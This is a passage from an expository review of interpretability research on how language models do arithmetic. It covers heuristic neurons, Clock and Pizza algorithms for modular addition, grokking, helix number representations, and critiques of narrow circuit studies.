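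| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | In subtraction, results divisible by 8; promotes 192, 384 and 288 most |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template | In addition, results with 6 as the tens digit; promotes 164, 163 and 464 most |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | In subtraction; promotes 0 most |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Results of 4, 5 or 7 |

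An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. For the rule "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180", it works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activity on every subtraction with operands from 0 to 300 and a result of at least 0.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activity by the logit that the neuron's value gives to the correct answer. The product measures how hard the neuron pushes towards that answer.
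3. Count the subtractions that fit the rule. There are 4,216 of them.
4. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest scores for this neuron.
5. Work out what share of these fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as an example of the heuristic.

For this neuron to match the rule, at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 subtractions would have to fall in the range. One neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

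The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating the number of wrong matches by hand, and it is much stricter for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responded at random would score about 0.09 on that rule. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so the same neuron would score about 0.5 on "the first operand is even", not far below the threshold. So the 91% figure is weaker evidence for heuristics than it looks, at least for the broadest rules, and the case for them depends more on what happens when researchers remove the neurons.

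### One subtraction, step by step

The study's running example is "226 - 68 =". The first MLP processes each token separately and adds information about it. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy information about both numbers and the minus sign to the "=" position.

The heuristics apply from layer 16 on. A neuron for even first operands should fire, because 226 is even. The layer 24 neuron for results between 150 and 180 also fires, and it promotes every answer in that range, including the correct one, 158. The neuron for results divisible by 8 should not fire, because 158 leaves a remainder of 6, and neither should the neuron for identical operands.

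The range neuron alone leaves 31 candidates, so other rules have to separate the right answer from the rest, as in the invented example for 46 + 38. For instance, one rule could pick out results with 5 as the tens digit, and another could pick out results that end in 8.

### Removing the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to check that these neurons produce the answers. In the first, they removed one heuristic at a time by setting all of its neurons to zero. They then tested the model on 100 questions that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it normally answers correctly. For example, "226 - 68 =" fits the heuristic "the first operand is even". Accuracy on the questions that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from a starting level of 95%, and accuracy on the others fell by less on average.

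The model still got most of the matching questions right. One reason is that a neuron's firing does not always match its heuristic exactly. For example, a neuron for even first operands may fire for most even numbers but not for 226. Another reason is that several heuristics support each answer, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

The second experiment therefore removed many heuristics at once. For each question, the researchers used the operands and the correct result to identify which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched them. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that should not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when the neurons came from heuristics that should apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

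This is good evidence that the labels mean something, because someone who knows only the question and the labels can predict which neurons the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the model has nothing more organised than a collection of separate rules. The researchers used the correct result to choose the neurons, so they were bound to pick many that promote it, and a more orderly procedure might need the same neurons. The experiments also don't show how a neuron that receives only information about 226 and 68 can respond to a result between 150 and 180. A rival account, in which some of the same models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotation, offers an explanation of that step.

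### Wrong answers and early training

If a model adds with a bag of heuristics, its mistakes should come from failures of those heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible failures in Llama3-8B. Too few heuristics might apply to a question, or enough might apply but contribute too little to the right answer. They compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The first explanation failed because, on average, more heuristic neurons matched the questions the model got wrong than the ones it got right. The second did a little better, since the heuristics' total push towards the correct answer was slightly stronger on the questions the model got right. With such a small difference and only 100 questions, this explanation is plausible but far from firm. The study also doesn't use it to predict which wrong answer the model will give, which would be a harder test.

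The researchers also tested whether the model first learns a different method that heuristics later replace. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published copies from many stages of training, and examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when it first does arithmetic reasonably well, to the end at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually over this period. At each stage, the heuristic neurons that would remain at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution from heuristic neurons. In the ablation by question, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

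Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely to have existed at any of these stages. That is a fair conclusion about Pythia-6.9B, but the fully trained model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so we would not expect it to contain a reliable algorithm. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, so its training history would be more informative, but the study does not include it.

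### Human categories and multi-digit tokens

Nikankin and colleagues caution about models that split numbers into single digits. They also point out that people chose the types of heuristic and may have imposed their own ideas on the model. Their study is also limited to questions written in bare symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* looks at the same kind of neuron in word problems and code.

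A neuron that fires for results from 900 to 999 shows the problem with human categories. It follows both a range rule and the rule "the hundreds digit is 9", and its map is the same under either description. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found such a neuron in Llama 3 8B while looking for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. It was in the group for the hundreds digit. A neuron for even results was in the group for the units digit, which determines whether a number is even. The researchers suggest that heuristics may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure. They looked at only a small sample of neurons and call the result preliminary, but it shows that different researchers can interpret the same neurons as either a loose collection of rules or parts of a more orderly method.

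Baeumel and colleagues also looked at Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. Given "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 has to produce 578 in one step, while Gemma 2 only has to produce the 5. In Gemma 2's later layers, they found a very large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens digit that shrinks sharply after layer 31, and no group for the units digit. The caution about tokens was therefore justified, since the two kinds of model solve different problems at the "=" sign.

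A model that writes the first digit of a sum first has to know whether the later digits will carry into it. Baeumel (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models rely on a heuristic that looks ahead by one digit. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so a rule that looks only as far as the tens would predict no carry and give 3. But the units add up to 12, which turns the 9 into a 10, and the answer is 402. According to the study, this heuristic limits how well models add several numbers at once, regardless of the models' size or how they split numbers into tokens.

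Errors in multiplication also seem to come from shortcuts. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that models soon learn the first and last digits of a long product but struggle with the middle ones. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 47 × 86 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 does. The middle digits depend on more of the input. The paper concludes that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and then add more complex ones, without learning the general method for multiplication. This is useful support for the heuristics view because it doesn't depend on labelling neurons by hand, although it concerns how models learn and where they fail more than what their neurons compute.

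### Are heuristics all there is?

Belinkov (2025), who worked on the arithmetic study, suggested in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that the bag of heuristics might tell us something about language models beyond arithmetic. He placed it somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. He also acknowledged that interpretability has so far dealt mostly with simple tasks and small models.

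*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a bag of heuristics "is all there is" in a neural network. A heuristic here is a simple, local function that the network has learned from its training data and that a person can understand. One might be "if the input mentions Michael Jordan, record that he is a basketball player". In this view, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs.

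This idea is looser than the one in the arithmetic study, where many rules influence the answer in parallel. Heuristics that build on one another can carry out long calculations. According to the post, networks may search or plan, but they would use heuristics to do it. The post also claims, with less confidence, that heuristics are "all you need", meaning that bigger models get better mainly by learning more heuristics and new ways to combine them, and that this may be enough to produce extremely capable AI.

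The post argues that if models with up to 70 billion parameters rely on heuristics even for arithmetic, the most algorithmic task imaginable, then they probably do so for less orderly tasks too. It also cites a network that seems to predict legal moves in Othello with many small rules. One objection is that a model with enough training would learn a general algorithm for addition. The author agrees that this is likely but expects AI to change the world before that happens.

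For interpretability, the practical suggestion is to study what a network's parts do with information, and to worry less about listing every feature that the network represents. An explanation would have to be faithful to what the network does, leave nothing out, include nothing unnecessary, and make sense to a person, perhaps with help from AI. More than one explanation might meet these conditions. The post describes three levels of success:

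- **Weak:** researchers can break down what the network does with any single input into heuristics, perhaps between a thousand and a million of them. The author admits to having made up these numbers. Such a list might say nothing about what the network would do with a slightly different input.
- **Medium:** researchers know all the heuristics that a network uses for a whole task, such as indirect object identification.
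- **Strong:** researchers know every heuristic in the network and how they all combine. The author's comment on this level is "Seems hard."

By this standard, the arithmetic study comes fairly close to medium success for a few operations in Llama3-8B. Its account is incomplete because 9% of the important neurons have no label and the labelled ones don't always follow their rules.

The author acknowledges weaknesses in the hypothesis, including the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers would find many of them even if complex structures accounted for most of the network's behaviour. This concern applies to the arithmetic study because it began with patterns that people could recognise on a map.

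A more serious weakness is that some versions of the hypothesis are impossible to disprove. Given enough heuristics, one can break almost any computation into them, including column addition, so these versions fit whatever researchers find. One reply is that the hypothesis also makes a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand the heuristics once they have them. But this claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis. Each logic gate in a computer chip is simple, yet nobody could work out what a program does by reading a list of gates. The objection is weaker for a single task such as addition, because rival accounts can make different predictions about the same model.

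### Comparing quantities with units

It would be fairer to define what counts as a heuristic before looking inside the model, and then test whether heuristics explain its behaviour better than the exact rule does. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, using questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and masses, in metric and imperial units.

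The right answer depends on what they call the quantity margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are base 10. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

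Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a simple rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. "Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm here. "Choose the larger unit" gets this pair right but fails on 300 cm and 1.2 m. The sign of the margin is always right, so it is not a heuristic. This definition depends only on the task, whereas the arithmetic study found its heuristics by looking at neurons.

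The models were more accurate when the two quantities were further apart. In one set of results, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was at least ten times the other, but 75% to 79% when the larger was less than 1.6 times the smaller. Any noisy method would produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't favour heuristics.

The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer to the other. They fitted linear formulas, each using different information about the two quantities, to 20,000 questions and tested them on 5,000 new ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Close questions have a margin within 0.2 of zero.

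| Information used for the prediction | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities converted to the same unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact difference between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristics that the researchers listed | 0.886 | 0.687 |

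The fourth row predicts the model's preferences on close questions far better than the third, even though it contains less information because it ignores how much larger one number or unit is than the other. If the model converted both quantities to the same unit and compared them, the second row should have done well.

The scores for all questions are less decisive than they look, because a linear formula assumes that a model's preference keeps growing in proportion to the margin. The preference may level off once the answer is obvious. When Sasaki and colleagues allowed for this, the exact margin gave the best predictions over all questions. It still did badly on close questions, where the differences between numbers and between units predicted the preference far better. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes mainly from the close questions.

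An intervention inside the model gave further support. The researchers used a trained method, distributed alignment search, to find one part of the model's state that carries the difference between the numbers and another that carries the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with its value from a different question. For example, if the first part comes from a question with the numbers 500 and 2, it contributes about 2.4. If the second comes from a question with centimetres and metres, it contributes −2. The total is about 0.4, so the model should choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was.

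In a version of the test that used the same pairs of original question and expected answer throughout, the model gave the expected answer 89.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate was 80.8% when the researchers looked instead for the two quantities on a common scale, and 77.7% when they looked for the two numbers and two units separately. Swapping the two parts, or choosing parts of the state at random, lowered the rate to about chance.

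This shows that the model handles numbers and units separately to some extent, but not that it handles them crudely. A model that followed the correct rule perfectly could also pass this test, because the expected answer comes from adding the two exact differences, which is the same rule written in another order. Only the predictions of the model's preferences favour crude cues over exact ones. Sasaki and colleagues say that heuristics are the best of the explanations they compared, but that they have not identified the mechanism and that exact and heuristic calculation may coexist in one model.

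Their results also apply only to models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which does write out its reasoning, often converted the units explicitly when given similar questions. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second.

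## The view that narrow tasks expose compact algorithms

The other main view is that a network can learn a compact algorithm for a narrow task, which researchers can recover and write down in a few lines. The clearest example comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, and some researchers believe general language models add numbers in a similar way.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. To add a and b modulo p, we divide a + b by p and take the remainder. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

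### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the network saw 30% of them in training. From its parameters and activity, the researchers worked out that it follows this procedure:

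1. Place a and b on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by the angle of c and take the cosine. The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.
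4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the results.

Leaving out the weight that the network gives each frequency, the logit of an answer c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For example, when p = 10 and k = 1, each number is 36° further round the circle than the one before, so a = 7 is at 252° and b = 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.31 and −0.95 for 7, and −1 and 0 for 5. The identities turn these into 0.31 and 0.95, the cosine and sine of 72°.

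The network still has to memorise a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, but that takes only 113 entries, while a table of sums would take 12,769.

Several checks support this account. The stored positions consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse. Removing everything else cut its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70%. For each of 433 neurons, the researchers also found a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing the neurons' real activity with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

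### Why several frequencies sharpen the answer

One circle is enough in principle to find the right answer, but nearby answers score almost as high. The table continues the example of 7 + 5 modulo 10.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
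| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.19. If these scores were the logits, the odds of the model choosing 2 over 3 would be 1.2 to 1. At k = 3, each number is 108° from the one before, so 2 and 3 are far apart. The numbers closest to 2 are now 5 and 9, which have low scores at k = 1. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives the correct answer a lead of 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1.

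A larger p makes the crowding worse. For p = 113, k = 1 alone would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of its neighbours. With equal weight on the five frequencies the network learned, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, worked out how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up m waves with randomly chosen frequencies to add modulo n. The right answer then beats every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

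m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6. If n is a hundred times larger, nine frequencies are enough for the same chance of a lead above 0.9. The required number grows with the logarithm of n, and the researchers found the same kind of growth when they counted frequencies in trained networks.

### Grokking

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is an example of grokking. It memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, but it did not start getting the other pairs right until after about 10,000 passes.

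Because the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could track how much the network relied on them throughout training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, and again with only those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied more and more on the five frequencies for its training examples, although its performance on new pairs barely changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised sums.

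The researchers attribute both changes to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking a network's parameters. Rotation handles every pair with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training data, performance on training examples and new pairs improved together, with no delay.

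Later work describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this account correctly predicted two further effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on less data. In semi-grokking, a network generalises late and only partly. The review adds that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

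Accuracy did not reveal the new method while it was forming. But the two loss measures require knowledge of the finished algorithm, so the researchers could not have used them to predict when grokking would happen. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

### The Pizza solution

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the rotation procedure the Clock and showed that networks can learn modular addition in other ways. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues held these weights constant and trained the network to add modulo 59. It still learned the task, but with a different procedure, which they called the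 Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places a and b on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. In the example with p = 10 and k = 1, the pairs (7, 5), (8, 4) and (1, 1) all sum to 2 modulo 10. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie at different distances along the line from the centre towards 6, and the midpoint of the third lies on the same line extended through the other side of the centre. Every pair with the same sum modulo 10 has its midpoint on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

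Both ends of a line stand for the same answer, so the network needs something like an absolute value. MLP neurons can easily compute this because many of them output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If one such neuron receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|.

The Pizza has a weakness, which its scores show:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

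The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 7 and 5 it is 0.81. For 7 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the circle, it is 0, so every answer gets the same score. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers opposite each other at one frequency can be close together at another. At k = 2, for instance, 7 and 2 are at the same point.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as expected under the Pizza procedure, while in a normal transformer it didn't. When they kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 33% with that one circle and 91% with three.

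They then trained many networks with settings between fully fixed and fully normal attention. The networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both procedures, on different circles.

Most of the networks did not store numbers on clean circles, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to find one neat algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test for a circle was very strict, so some of the networks that failed it may have been close to circular, but Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the non-circular networks add.

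### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare that algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of points, which a programmer can write with different data structures without changing the method.

They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. To find 7 + 5 modulo 10, for example, we only need to know that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it is 2 or 7, and that it is even, so it is 2. This works because 10 is 2 × 5 and these factors have no common divisor greater than 1. It does not work for the moduli 59 and 113, which are prime.

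McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, which also works for primes. In the exact version, each test picks out a set of numbers with the same remainder. In the approximate version, a neuron picks out numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Each neuron narrows down the answer, and the sum over several frequencies clearly favors one answer. Both the Clock and the Pizza fit this description.

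To test it, the researchers trained networks with one to four layers, including the types that learn the Clock and the Pizza. When they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves, the networks in most cases stayed as accurate as before. Networks trained to add modulo 66, which has several factors, more often learned frequencies that matched exact remainders. Both results support the idea, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first. The paper also doesn't explain why simple networks with one hidden layer use about n/2 frequencies, while those that have another layer or can learn how to represent the input numbers use only a few.

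The large share of networks without clean circles does not directly contradict this account, because Zhong and colleagues classified networks by how they store the input numbers, while McCracken and colleagues looked at the neurons. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that the different networks all compute the same map from a torus to a circle but take different intermediate steps. Each point on the torus, the surface of a doughnut, represents a pair of angles, and the matching point on the circle represents their sum.

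Whether this counts as finding one algorithm depends on how much detail an explanation should include. From the abstract version, we can predict roughly how many frequencies to expect, but not that a network will do badly with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because only the Pizza has that problem.

### The same waves in language models

Nanda did not expect his network's Fourier mathematics, which describes numbers using waves, to apply to other problems, because modular addition is "weird". But in late 2022 he suggested that people studying two-digit addition in GPT-J look in the residual stream for the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b + x)/100, where x is a possible carry.

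The advice makes sense because parts of ordinary addition also wrap around. The last digit of a sum repeats every 10 numbers, and whether the sum is even or odd repeats every 2. A wave with frequency k in Nanda's formula repeats every 100/k numbers, so waves with k = 1, 10, 20 and 50 have periods of 100, 10, 5 and 2.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports such waves in GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition. When the model adds 15 and 93, slow waves favour answers near 108, and faster waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, identify the exact answer. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, with errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs reduced it to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6.

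The fast waves seemed to come from the model's earlier training on text. A copy that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition had no fast waves and was often wrong by one. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) qualifies this result, reporting that when a model learns addition from scratch, how it splits numbers into tokens determines whether the waves appear.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) made the fullest case that general language models add by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far worse in the heuristics study by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and wrote the problems in symbols alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction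 before each sum, which improved accuracy significantly.

They first looked at how GPT-J represents a single number after its first layer. The states contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. There was also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 formed nearly a straight line. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the angle gives the position within a turn and the height gives the overall size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a generalised helix, with four circles and one line:

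a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That makes nine quantities for each number. They chose the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because our number system is base 10.

To add two numbers, a model would add their angles on every circle. The table shows this for 7 + 5.

| Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 5 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
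| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 18° | 43.2° | It is around 12 |

The researchers used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, overwrote the state at that number with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. For comparison, they patched in the full state, the circles without the line, a polynomial in a, and the first nine principal components. Principal components are the directions in which the states vary most, so the first nine preserve as much of the variation as any nine directions can. The table gives the effect at the best layer for each task.

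| Task | Full state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

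For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the full state, while the principal components recovered 73%. This is good evidence that the helix captures what the model uses, and not just what varies most. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

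The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. The equation is the clearest evidence of a gap, because the model only has to repeat a. The helix must therefore leave out some useful information that the state contains about the number.

These results support Nanda's advice about GPT-J, since the four periods are among those in his formula. His guess that the mathematics would not carry over was too pessimistic for ordinary addition and subtraction, but it was more accurate for multiplication and division.

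### How GPT-J moves, combines and reads the helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

1. **Moving:** attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. **Combining:** the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, perhaps with help from a few attention heads.
3. **Reading out:** the MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn the new helix into logits.

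A small part of the model performs most of this computation. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs. The researchers distinguished combining from reading out by measuring how each MLP affected the answer. Up to layer 18, the helix for a + b described the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and these outputs mostly affected the answer through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affected the logits more directly. This agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-J's MLPs around layer 20 carry information about the result.

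The researchers also examined the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons fixed at their averages, the model still got about 80% of the tested sums right. They described the input to each neuron with a formula that combined straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real ones. The formulas depended mainly on a and b in layers 14 to 18 and more on a + b in later layers, as expected from the three stages.

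GPT-J's mistakes also fit the account. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final stage, where the strongest wave in the logits usually has a period of 10 and so also favours the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. Missed carries should have made answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The errors are useful support for the account, although a heuristic for the last digit could also cause them.

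A model could also add numbers using their positions along the straight line. To see why GPT-J might not do this, the researchers fitted a line to its representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance. Yet adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small inaccuracies lead to wrong answers. The circles with short periods put neighbours far apart, which is also why extra frequencies help in modular addition.

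### The missing step and the case of Llama

The largest gap in this account is how the model combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for a + b appears after the helices for a and b, but not how the MLPs produce it. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate the calculation. This matters because a network can start with numbers on circles and end with the correct angle without following the Clock's steps, as the Pizza does.

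The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. It represents the input numbers on a helix, but patching in the helix for a + b at the last token had less effect than in the other two. The researchers suggest that Llama uses a modified or additional method because its MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the state.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) have since filled part of this gap in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12, as a small network trained on that task would, even though it represents the months on a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its state from such a question into an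 ordinary addition, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month.

The addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write the sum as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

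Each neuron belongs to a group with one period, and the group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the sum on that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows point to 22. Switching off just the two neurons with a period of 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or vice versa.

The gated MLPs that Kantamneni and Tegmark saw as a complication may help explain how Llama combines the numbers. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the month, weekday or hour and the other to the number being added. The neuron then multiplies the two readings, as the Clock requires. The explanation is less complete for ordinary addition, where both readings in every neuron respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

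## The view that narrow tasks say little about large networks

Researchers who study how models add, whether they find heuristics or rotations, hope to learn something about large networks in general. Sceptics doubt that they will, arguing that these researchers choose tasks that are unusually easy to explain, notice mainly the simplest structures, spend too much expert time on each case, and produce little that anyone can use.

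### Choosing tasks that are likely to work

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the argument about choice of task in his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", a series of blog posts from early 2023 that he discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). He complained that the researchers behind the main circuit studies had not explained why they chose their tasks, none of which seemed especially important for AI safety. If researchers try several tasks and publish the one with a clean circuit, this resembles p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many analyses and reports only the one that worked.

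Casper also objected to the kind of task studied. A short program can solve modular addition or indirect object identification (IOI), so the researcher starts with a good guess about what the network does. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve that way. Casper therefore expects failures in advanced AI systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

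He added that the search itself may produce some of the circuits. Earlier research had shown that one can "train" a network on a task just by deleting the parts that don't help. A search that keeps whatever preserves performance may therefore find a subnetwork that can do the task, even if the full network does it differently.

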